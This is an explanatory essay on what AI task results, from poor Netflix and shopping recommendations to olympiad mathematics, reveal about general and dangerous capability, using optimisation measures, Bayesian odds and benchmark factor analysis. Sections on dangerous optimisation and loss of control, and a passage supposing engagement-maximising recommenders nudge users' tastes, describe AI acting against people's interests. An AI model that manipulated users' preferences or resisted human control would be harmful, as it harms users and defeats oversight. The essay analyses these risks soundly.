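# What present AI task performance shows about general and dangerous capability

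## The question and how evidence bears on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some tasks very well and others badly. In much of the public argument about their dangers, people see a system do well or badly at a familiar task and draw conclusions about whether AI will soon be able to cause harm on a very large scale, which nobody can observe yet.

People draw two opposite conclusions of this kind. One is that AI is no threat because it makes bad recommendations. Troy Lowry, in *AI Plotting Global Takeover?*, a column for the US Law School Admission Council, writes that he will not worry about AI taking over the world until it can suggest purchases he has not already searched for. The other conclusion is that AI will soon do everything because it can prove theorems. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical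 Olympiad, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Harder results have followed. The reasoning is that if AI can do mathematics, which is among the hardest things people do, it will soon be able to do easier things too.

Either conclusion might be true, but each generalizes from one task to AI as a whole. How much the result supports either conclusion depends on which system did the task, under what conditions, and what else would have produced the same result.

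### Performance and capability

Task performance is how well a system does on a particular task under particular conditions. Capability is what the system can do when someone draws its abilities out well, and it may exceed anything observers have seen. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions a tester should report, including the settings, the tools the system can use and the limit on how much text it may process. The same model can score differently when these conditions change. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting the best out of a model through better prompts, tools, more computing power and sometimes extra training.

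Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes evaluation that records how well a system does on a test from evaluation that tries to measure the hidden factors behind the result. These factors are hard to isolate because every task calls on several abilities at once, so evaluators have to infer each one from varied performance data. Burden's view of capability is close to Harding and Sharadin's conditional account, in which a model has the capability to do x if it succeeds at x when its output is best described as directed at doing x. Many apparent failures don't meet this condition. For example, a chatbot that declines to explain how to pick a lock, or plays a character who knows nothing about locks, has given no evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

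A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, even when the model was plainly attempting the task. The wording may have been ambiguous, randomness in the model's text generation may have led to a wrong answer, or the scoring software may have misread a correct one. For these reasons, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, and defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items. This definition deals with noise but does less well with poor elicitation, since a model that fails every item because it lacks a calculator also shows a stable pattern. Single successes need similar care, because the model may have seen the question during training.

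### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

The word "AI" usually refers to different machines in the two opening arguments. A recommender system, which picks and ranks items for a user from a large collection, is typically narrow, meaning that engineers build it for one kind of task. They train it on records of what people clicked, watched or bought, and it learns to predict from a user's past behaviour what that user will choose next.

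A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, learns from broad data and can do many kinds of task. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and learns the patterns in them. A language model does this mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward is sometimes based on human preferences, and in mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right.

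A poor film suggestion and a good proof therefore tend to come from systems with different training, inputs and purposes. Evidence about one system bears on the other only with a further claim, such as that both reflect the best that current methods can do.

### Optimisation, and what makes it dangerous

Discussions of AI takeover concern a particular kind of ability, which many writers call optimisation: steering outcomes towards a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, an early and influential essay by a writer on AI risk, proposes a way to measure it. List the possible outcomes and rank them by how well they satisfy the goal. Then find the share of outcomes at least as good as the one the process actually reached. The smaller the share, the smaller the target it hit. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm turns the share into bits:

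optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ number of possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which a process reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, a share of one quarter, so the optimisation power is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so reaching the best outcome would take 3 bits, and 20 bits correspond to a share of about one in a million. If the outcomes are not equally likely to begin with, the measure uses the probability of doing at least this well without the optimiser instead of the share.

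The measure has known faults. It uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the second best of three counts the same whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. It also ignores the resources used. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that an exhaustive search would usually win on such a scale, however long it took. Yudkowsky's remedy is to reserve the word "intelligence" for something narrower than raw power. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets with modest resources in many areas. He quotes with approval a similar definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He also accepts that nobody can calculate the bits for most real problems, so the measure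 is useful mainly for making the idea exact.

Suppose a recommender chooses from a catalogue of 1,024 films and picks one that the viewer would place in the top four. Four in 1,024 is 1 in 256, which is 8 bits on this scale. That is respectable steering, but only within the catalogue. The system does not act to stop the viewer from cancelling the subscription, or the company from replacing it with a rival product. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was far stronger within its domain and just as confined to it. Yudkowsky observes that Kasparov could have knocked the machine off the table, and it could not have countered this because its model of the world contained only a chessboard.

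Dangerous optimisation means pursuing a goal effectively across many domains, despite obstacles and resistance, and causing severe harm as a result. This excludes a powerful optimiser whose goals suit people, which is a benefit, though Yudkowsky stresses that power does not guarantee good goals. It also excludes an optimiser with harmful goals but little power, which can do little damage, and one that is powerful in only a single domain, which people remain free to stop from outside that domain. It is a large question which abilities a system would need to overcome determined opposition, but taste in films is not obviously one of them.

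The definition is also narrower than "harmful AI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers criminals who use AI to write malicious code, and systems that give misleading advice in high-stakes settings. Neither harm requires an AI that pursues its own goal against resistance. The report's closest category to dangerous optimisation is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

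### From a score to a conclusion

Judging danger from a test result takes two steps, which Gregory Lewis (2026) calls hops in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress. The first goes from the measurement to the thing it is meant to measure, and the second goes from that thing to whatever one cares about. Someone who reads a mathematics score as a sign of danger has to infer mathematical ability from the score, and then infer the capacity for dangerous optimisation from mathematical ability. Ambiguous questions, poor elicitation and leaked answers can make the first inference unreliable. Even a perfect mathematics test would not show how much mathematical ability has to do with overcoming human opposition.

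The second move is often safe enough with people, because someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. Employers and universities rely on it when they select people by exam. Whether AI models show the same pattern, and how far it extends beyond the tests, has to be measured rather than assumed from experience with human test-takers.

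A test score that is only loosely linked to ability can still support a ranking. In Lewis's example, a pupil who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who scores four, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better. Measuring the size of the gap requires a scale on which every unit means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability.

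Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 problems that are hard for most people. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A model that solves half of the FrontierMath problems is not halfway to automating mathematics. If a new model gains 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems, either because its mathematical skill improved broadly or because a single technique solved 60 similar questions. Someone has to look at which problems the model solved to tell the difference. Sometimes even the ranking is doubtful. Vaintrob describes a case in which one model solves about 40% of the easier problems and 20% of the hardest tier, while another solves 60% and 5%, which makes it hard to say which is better at mathematics.

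These doubts bear on both opening arguments, because "nearly able to do everything" and "nowhere near dangerous" are both claims about how far AI is from some level of capability. Scores can often support a comparison, such as "better than last year's model at proofs".

### How much a result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to put numbers on the remaining question. Call dangerous capability "near" if a system capable of dangerous optimisation will exist within some stated period, say five years, and "far" otherwise. In odds form the rule is:

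P(near | result) ÷ P(far | result) = [P(near) ÷ P(far)] × [P(result | near) ÷ P(result | far)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if dangerous capability is near than if it is far. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who starts by giving "near" a probability of 20% has odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

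Suppose an AI product makes a poor recommendation. Such failures are common, and they would probably remain common even if dangerous capability were near, since companies would still run cheap narrow systems in their shops and film services. Let the probability of the failure be 0.90 if dangerous capability is near and 0.95 if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. The odds that dangerous capability is near fall from 0.25 to about 0.237, and the probability falls from 20% to about 19%.

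The failure may well feel like stronger evidence than that. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests this is because people give no credit for solutions they find obvious, so a machine that misses one looks worse than merely unskilled. But that feeling comes from how easy the task is for humans, while the likelihood ratio depends on how probable the failure is under each of two possible states of AI.

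Repeated failures add less evidence when they share a cause. Twenty independent failures with the same likelihood ratio would lower the probability from 20% to about 8%, but twenty poor suggestions from one shopping site are far from independent. Vaintrob makes a similar point about benchmarks, guessing that 20 of them with the same trend might be worth about three data points. Three independent failures would lower the probability only from 20% to between 17% and 18%.

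Suppose that a general-purpose model succeeds at a difficult task, and that this success has a probability of 0.6 if dangerous capability is near and 0.1 if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds that dangerous capability is near rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and the probability rises from 20% to 60%.

That shift depends almost entirely on the 0.1 chance assigned to seeing such a success in a world where dangerous capability is still far off. Someone who puts that chance at 0.5 gets a ratio of 1.2 and ends at about 23%. Lowry in effect reasons this way about AI's superhuman results in chess and protein folding, arguing that a machine could master these limited domains with clearly defined rules and still be far from mastering human affairs. Someone who thinks mathematics is different would have to argue that research-level proof draws on abilities that chess does not, and that those abilities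 carry over to other work.

The strength of evidence depends on how probable a result is under each of two hypotheses, and people can easily consider only one. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky holds that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimiser because they would be so improbable without one. A commenter on the essay gave a counterexample. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the vicinity would exert at least 100 bits. Then an outcome of exactly 10 bits is evidence that no optimiser was at work, although chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Someone impressed by an AI's proof can make the same mistake. Even if the proof would have seemed very unlikely to come from a merely clever program, the size of the update also depends on how likely it was to come from a generally capable one.

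## What poor recommendations show about AI capability

Lowry bases his case on two examples. In the first, someone shops online for boots, buys a pair, and then sees adverts for boots for weeks. The second is Netflix, which Lowry considers one of the best recommendation engines. When he wrote, it was offering him a Jerry Seinfeld stand-up routine, some minor Monty Python, the comedy *School of Rock* and a Creedence Clearwater Revival concert film. He traces each suggestion to something he had just watched or looked up, such as a *Seinfeld* binge or a documentary about Taylor Swift. He grants that the suggestions are good, but he did not want to watch any of them. Friends had given him better recommendations, including films like *John Wick* that he would not have watched otherwise.

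He adds that Netflix sorts its subscribers into about 1,300 taste groups, averaging almost 200,000 people each, and that a spreadsheet could in theory do everything the system does, though far too slowly. He suggests that nobody is afraid of a spreadsheet. But a vast and very slow spreadsheet could also do the arithmetic behind a large language model, so we can't use the comparison to distinguish weak systems from strong ones.

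His examples do support a stronger argument. Few uses of AI have had as much data, money and feedback as recommendation. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) puts Netflix viewing in the first half of 2026 at 97 billion hours, about 80% of it driven by recommendations. Viewers respond to a suggestion within seconds, and engineers can test a change on millions of people. If recommendations are still mediocre after twenty years of this, perhaps human wants are hard to optimise for. That would matter for dangerous capability, since an AI trying to manipulate people would presumably need to predict what they respond to.

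This argument works only if the suggestions are poor by a fair standard, and poor because people are hard to model. The second condition is more doubtful, because a recommender can make poor suggestions for many reasons that have little to do with how well AI can model people.

### How a suggestion reaches the screen

Most recommenders run in a loop. The company logs what users do, software picks candidate items, a model ranks them by predicted response, business rules adjust the list, the app displays it, and the user's reaction goes back into the log.

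The advertising system shows boot adverts to people who have already bought boots because, as Lowry himself says, it tracks which sites a person visits but has no record of the purchase. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of every 100 people who looked at boots have since bought a pair and will ignore further boot adverts. Of the other 40, 2% will click on a boot advert, while 0.1% of all 100 will click on an advert for something unrelated. The boot advert then gets 0.8 clicks per 100 people, and the unrelated one gets 0.1. The boot advert is therefore the best choice the system can make from that log, even though it annoys most of the people who see it. A far more intelligent system with the same log would probably choose it too.

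Even a complete log is hard to interpret. In *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), Guo, Lee and colleagues at Netflix explain that views and clicks combine the effects of a title's quality, the model's behaviour, how the page presents the title and how large an audience it reaches. A play may also come from someone else in the house, since many households share an account.

The software then has to cut a catalogue of thousands or billions of items down to a shortlist. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes the usual arrangement, a cascade in which successive models narrow the selection before a final one ranks what is left. Kuaishou's recommenders receive more than 400,000 requests a second and must answer each in under half a second, which keeps the models small. Communication and storage used over half of the serving resources. If an early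 stage discards a film the viewer would have loved, later stages can't recover it. Less popular titles are at a particular disadvantage because few people have watched them. Aridor and colleagues model a recommender that falls back on popular titles whenever its evidence about the others is weak.

Ranking requires a target, usually a measurable response. Netflix optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which it treats as stand-ins for whether a member will keep subscribing. These signals measure engagement, which can differ from satisfaction. RetailWire's *Should retailers ditch five-star ratings?* reports that when Netflix compared members' star ratings with their viewing, it found that they often gave documentaries five stars and low-brow comedies three, but watched the comedies much more often. A system that learned from the ratings would recommend documentaries that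 people leave unwatched, while one that learned from viewing would recommend comedies that people don't much respect. It is not obvious which of these is the mistake. The *OneRec Technical Report* acknowledges that the field has no good definition of a "good" recommendation.

Business rules and commercial goals also make it harder to judge a system's capability from its recommendations. Kuaishou has hundreds of competing goals from users, video creators and the platform itself, and these act at different stages of the cascade. The platform may suggest a video because a new creator needs an audience, but the viewer will see only a bad guess.

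*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes a home page of about 40 rows with up to 75 videos each, and reports that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. In rows labelled "Because You Watched", an algorithm lists the titles most similar to one the member has seen. Lowry's complaint that Netflix recommends things very close to what he has just watched therefore partly describes something the page is designed to do. The page also deliberately mixes rows for different moods and different members of a household, so some of what a viewer rejects may be meant for someone else.

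Finally, the viewer's reaction becomes new training data. People can react only to the titles they see, so the data contains little information about their interest in titles the system never showed them, and a poor early guess about someone's taste can persist for a long time.

### How good the suggestions are, and how good they could be

It is more useful to compare Netflix's recommendations with what viewers would do without them than to ask, as Lowry does, whether Netflix seems to read his mind. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the choices of two million Netflix users among some 7,000 titles. They estimated that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, recommending whatever is most popular would reduce it by 12%, and going back to matrix factorisation would reduce it by 4%. Matrix factorisation,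 which Netflix used about ten years earlier, describes each viewer and each title by a short list of numbers.

These figures reveal little about how well the present recommendations fit viewers, because total viewing would not fall very far even if the recommendations became useless. Viewers also search for titles and carry on with series they have started, and a page that shows hundreds of titles at random will contain something watchable. Lowry makes this last point in a footnote, noting that his own screen offered well over a thousand titles if he kept scrolling. The gain of about 4% from a decade of work by a rich company therefore supports the stronger argument less than it first appears to. The same model gives some evidence that the recommendations fit fairly well. Zielnicki and colleagues compared people who received a recommendation with average users who did not, and divided the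 difference in their chance of watching the title into three parts. About 51% came from existing taste, 7% from the general effect of showing anyone a title, and the remaining 42% from choosing people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect.

Recommendation algorithms are still improving. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix ran an experiment with more than 8.5 million people, keeping some subscribers on a frozen version of its algorithms while others received every update. Aridor and colleagues report that the updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. Days with at least one play rose by 0.21%, roughly 5% of the previous decade's gain. Two months is under 2% of a decade, so this is about three times the average pace. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods, but it gives no sign that progress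 has stalled.

There is a wall somewhere, though, because people are inconsistent. If someone rates the same film on several occasions, the ratings will scatter around an average. The best any system can do is predict the average, and the scatter remains as error:

typical error² = (scatter of the person's own ratings)² + (prediction − the person's average)²

Suppose a viewer's repeated ratings of the same film have a standard deviation of 0.7 stars. A system that predicts the viewer's average exactly still has a typical error of 0.7 stars, assuming it can't observe anything that explains the variation, such as the viewer's mood. A system that misses the average by half a star has a typical error of √(0.49 + 0.25), or 0.86 stars. Researchers call the lower limit, here 0.7 stars, the "magic barrier". *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) adds that the barrier is uncertain, because researchers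 have to estimate it from a few repeated ratings. A system can therefore have reached the barrier even though its measured error is still above the estimate.

People often give the same item different ratings when asked more than once. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes a user study in which people rated film trailers several times. Of them, 35% were consistent throughout, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) also had people re-rate trailers, and found that 27% were consistent and 49% gave three or more different ratings to the same item. These results differ too much for the exact percentages to be reliable. Both studies used trailers, and opinions of a whole film may be steadier.

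The Netflix Prize shows how the barrier limits even a serious attempt at the problem. In October 2006 Netflix released about 100 million ratings by about 480,000 users and offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict withheld ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012), predicting each film's average rating gave a typical error of about 1.05 stars, and Cinematch's error was 0.9525. More than 50,000 contestants took part. In July 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. A rival team matched that score to four decimal places but lost because it submitted twenty minutes later. The paper suggests that this is close to the best anyone can do with that data, because human ratings are erratic.

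Three years of work reduced the error by only a tenth of a star, but unavoidable scatter in the ratings hides much of the progress. If that scatter were 0.7 stars, as in the illustration, the part of the error that a better system could remove would have fallen from about 0.65 to 0.49 stars, or almost a quarter.

Netflix did not use all of this progress. FlowingData (2012) quotes the company's explanation that the further accuracy gains "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" needed to put them into production. Netflix had also shifted its focus by then. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that it had learned from streaming data that there were better ways to help people than predicting stars, though it still used algorithms from the competition to predict ratings. So, for ordinary business reasons, viewers in those years got worse suggestions than the known methods allowed.

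The barrier explains less than it may seem to. A viewer whose ratings scatter by 0.7 stars will still put a film they rate at 4.5 on average above one they rate at 2.5 about 98% of the time, if the scatter follows a bell curve. Inconsistency therefore explains predictions that are off by a fraction of a star, but not recommendations of films the viewer dislikes. The stronger argument is still right that some of what people do is unpredictable from the available records, and greater intelligence would not remove that limit for a recommender or for anything more dangerous.

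### What language models changed

If human wants were the main obstacle to good recommendations, better AI methods should have made little difference. Several large platforms tried such methods in 2025 and 2026.

Most of the new systems are "generative". They give each item a short sequence of codes, arranged so that similar items share codes, and then predict the next item's codes much as a language model predicts the next word. Some use only the design of a language model and train it on the platform's own records, while others start from an existing language model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the second kind, built at YouTube. It explains that an existing language model does this job badly because its training included no records of what the platform's users watched and little about the platform's catalogue. The team therefore trained the model further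 on about 260 billion tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides its input), with half of the examples coming from watch histories and half from descriptions of videos, and then trained it to predict clicks. YouTube now uses the resulting model in its recommendations.

Cost still limits how recommenders use large language models. *S-GRec* (2026) describes an advertising recommender on the Chinese platform WeChat that uses a large language model only during training, to judge the candidates, because running one for each request was too expensive. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes a short plain-language profile of each viewer's interests, along with new topics the viewer might like. A small model writes the profile in the background, before the viewer's next visit. It learned the task from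 Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in 2024. Anyone who judges the state of AI by the videos in such a feed is therefore judging it by a small model trained to imitate one that is several generations old.

Two more papers report results from live tests, in which a platform gives a new recommender to some users and compares them with the rest. *OneLoc* (2025) tests a system that recommends local shops and services on Kuaishou, and *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) tests one that recommends products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site.

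| System | Compared with | Change in the live test |
|---|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou's existing system | Time in the app +0.54% (main app), +1.24% (Lite app) |
| *OneLoc* | Kuaishou's existing multi-stage system | Sales value +21.0%, orders +17.9%, new buyers +23.0% |
| *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* | A traditional recommender | Sales value +25.3% |
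| *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* | An earlier generative recommender | Sales value +3.4% |

The sales figures are large. The test on 1688, which ran for 15 days in September and October 2026, found a 25.3% gain (95% confidence interval 21.6% to 29.0%). It replaced one whole system with another, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the language-model design. Time in an app and money spent are also different quantities, so a 21% rise in one doesn't show whether a 1% rise in the other is small. Still, the older systems clearly left a lot of room for improvement. At least part of their mediocrity came from methods and budgets, whereas the stronger argument requires it to have come from people.

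Sales and viewing time are again measures of engagement, but a few tests come closer to what Lowry wanted when he complained that Netflix rarely tries to broaden his horizons. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) describes more than 30 days of live tests on a short-video platform with billions of users, in which Gemini 1.5 helped pick topics outside a viewer's habits. Gemini's suggestions were more novel and of higher quality than those of the models then in use. Wang and colleagues likewise report that viewers were more satisfied and explored more.

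One result in their paper supports the opposing view. In offline tests of how well models summarise a viewer's interests, the mid-sized and largest Gemini models clearly beat the smallest, but the largest did no better than the mid-sized one. They interpret this as a plateau in the reasoning the task needs. Another possible explanation is that the watch history contains too little information about the viewer for a larger model to find more.

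Better optimisation did not always improve suggestions for everyone. When Kuaishou tested a successor to its first generative recommender, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), engagement rose but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the Lite version. New videos have no record of clicks, so a system optimised for predicted engagement is less likely to show them.

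### The opposite inference

Some people conclude from the same systems that AI is already optimising against human interests. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the basis for this view. Social media companies try to maximise engagement, and people engage more with extreme views than with moderate ones, so the recommendations increase polarisation. People who hold this view argue that if a simple recommender can do that, a more capable system with a badly chosen goal would do far worse.

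This combines a claim about what recommenders show people with a claim about how the recommendations affect them. Researchers test the first with audits, which record what a platform recommends under set conditions. Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, combined 151 audits from 33 studies of YouTube, Google Search, Twitter, Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and others. They found that about 8% to 10% of recommendations were bad, meaning potentially harmful, such as misinformation or content unsafe for children, rather than merely unwelcome. In the smaller set of audits that also counted protective recommendations, about a quarter of recommendations were protective. The audits found spirals, in which one bad recommendation leads to more, but spirals of good recommendations were more likely.

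A rate of 8% to 10% is high for a consumer product that billions of people use, and Hilbert and colleagues compare it with the level of defects that US regulators allow in food. But one would expect a higher rate from a system that had discovered that harm was the best way to increase engagement. The rate also doesn't measure how much the algorithm added to people's exposure, because some would have looked for such material anyway. Hilbert and colleagues make no claim about how much harm the recommendations caused.

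The second claim, that recommenders change what people want or believe, is harder to test. An experiment would have to vary recommendations at random and then measure people's choices or opinions somewhere the recommender has no influence. The Netflix experiment varied recommendations at random and showed that they change what people watch. Viewing shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and a standard measure of concentration fell by 1.2%. But the experiment measured viewing only on Netflix, and people who watch something different because it appears on the first row have not necessarily changed their tastes.

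Evidence from outside the platforms is weaker in another way, because it concerns whole apps, including friends, photographs and messages, and so cannot isolate the recommender. Hilbert and colleagues cite reviews that find a correlation of about −0.12 between well-being and the use of digital technology or social media, which corresponds to 1% to 2% of the variation in well-being. They also cite leaked Instagram research in which one in five teenagers said the app made them feel worse about themselves, while 37% said it made them feel better. The correlation in the reviews also does not show whether use affects well-being or well-being affects use.

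The worry that recommendation systems change people's preferences has a sound basis in theory. A system that learns to maximise viewing over months would score well by serving a person's tastes or by nudging them towards something easier to serve, and training would reward both equally. Audits of content do not show whether a given platform's system has nudged its users' tastes in this way.

If the answer is yes, the harm would be real and might be widespread, but it would still be some way from dangerous optimisation. A recommender can act only by showing a list of items, and Netflix's engineers freely replaced parts of their system throughout those 60 days. Recommenders may well be good evidence that a system that is weak at almost everything can still do harm if its target is badly chosen. That is a reason to take targets seriously, but we can learn little from it about how close a much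 more capable system is. Experiments on AI persuasion, in which a model deliberately tries to change someone's mind, are more directly relevant to that question.

### Which failures would be informative

Most bad recommendations are about equally likely whether the best AI models are weak or strong (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because their causes don't depend on how good those models are. An advertiser without purchase records will keep showing boots to people who already own them. A film service that has half a second for each request will keep using small models, and a platform that earns money from viewing time will keep ranking by viewing time.

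Poor recommendations are stronger evidence of weak capability when these other causes are ruled out. A better test would give a leading general-purpose model a person's full viewing history, unlimited questions, and ample time and computing power, and ask it to choose films the person will still be glad to have watched a week later. A close friend and a list of popular titles would also supply choices, and the viewer would not know the source of each. If the model repeatedly did no better than the popular list, that would be a real sign that it is weak at modelling people. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 0.4 if dangerous capability is near and 0.7 if it is far (again, invented figures). The ratio is 0.57, so someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that it is near would drop to 12.5%. The shop's bad suggestion in the earlier example moved the same person only to about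 19%.

Even then, the result would be evidence against danger only to the extent that danger depends on knowing individual tastes. Using a friend as the comparison also affects the result more than Lowry's anecdote suggests. A friend knows things that aren't in any watch history, and people remember the tip that led to a favourite film better than the ones they ignored.

If a person tells a general-purpose model that they have just bought boots and it then suggests more boots, missing data can't explain the mistake, because the model had the fact and failed to use it. One such mistake could be chance, but repeated mistakes under good elicitation would show that the model is weak at following a situation from one sentence to the next. That weakness would hamper it in many tasks besides shopping.

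The same reasoning applies to the event Lowry is waiting for, which is a shop suggesting something good that he has not searched for. A shop could get much closer to doing this by buying better data about what he already owns, without any advance in AI.

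## Whether abilities rise together across models

Anyone who takes an AI's mathematics result as a sign of wider ability is applying a rule that works fairly well for people. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, recounts how the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in the early twentieth century that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even unrelated ones. Spearman proposed that a single trait, which he called general intelligence, explained the pattern.

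A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1, where one always falls as the other rises, through 0, where they have no linear relation, to 1, where they rise and fall together perfectly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that the average correlation between human mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and that the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

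Psychologists still disagree about what the general factor is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes a well-established statistical regularity from the theory that a single mental capacity causes it. Critics have argued since 1916 that test scores would also correlate if each test drew on an overlapping selection of many small abilities. The same dispute arises over AI only if AI models show the regularity.

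### From a table of scores to one dimension

To find out, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. It takes four steps:

1. Standardise the scores. For each benchmark, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the average. Every benchmark then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so none dominates because its scores happen to be widely spread.
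2. Compute the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
3. Take the leading component. Among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, find the set for which the weighted sum varies most from model to model. The variance of that sum is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, written λ₁.
4. Read off its share of the variance. With K benchmarks the total variance is K, so the share is λ₁ ÷ K.

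If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, or none at all, the result is simple:

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

The share of variance explained by the first principal component is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks with an average pairwise correlation of 0.73 give a share of 75%. Unrelated benchmarks give 8% if there are twelve of them and 25% if there are only four.

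Krakauer applies the method to 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, programming and two levels of mathematics. The largest eigenvalue is 4.50, or 90% of the total. The five weights all lie between 0.44 and 0.46, so the component is nearly a plain average of the standardised scores. To test whether chance could explain this result, he used parallel analysis, shuffling each benchmark's scores across the models 10,000 times to remove any real relation between the benchmarks. The largest eigenvalue exceeded 2.06 in only 5% of the shuffles. The second component, with 7% of the variance, was no larger than expected by chance.

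Factor analysis is a related method that starts from an assumption about how the scores arise:

standardised score = (loading of the benchmark × general ability of the model) + remainder

Factor analysis treats general ability as a latent variable, which is inferred from the scores rather than observed. A benchmark's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on general ability. The remaining variance comes from measurement error and whatever is peculiar to that benchmark. If the loading is 0.81, general ability accounts for 0.81², or 66%, of the variance in the benchmark's scores. Principal component analysis doesn't separate out these other sources of variance, so it usually gives a higher percentage for the same scores. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

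### What the studies found

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three dimensions of ability rather than one. It analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors together explained 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in so small a sample. Models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so a change that improved one ability may have harmed another. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, and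 29 models are few for 27 tasks.

In larger samples, one general factor accounted for most of the variance in test scores. Ilić found that it accounted for 85% among 1,232 models from a public leaderboard. But 19 of the 22 tests were sections of the same multiple-choice exam, and many of the models were probably near-copies, since anyone can make a small change to an open model and submit it. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies, which reduced 3,862 models to 591, and compared the rest on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Every pair of tests correlated positively, by 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

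The general factor is stronger in these models than in people. One reason is that the models' scores contain less noise, because models don't get tired or distracted and half of the tests had more than 500 questions, far more than a person could sit through. Another is that the tests resembled one another. None involved spatial ability, for example, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the figure. They therefore declined to call the result artificial general intelligence.

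In more recent work that covers the leading models and harder tests, the research group Epoch AI compared model rankings on 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's performance on a mathematics test therefore predicts its programming performance nearly as well as it predicts its performance on another mathematics test. However, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common.

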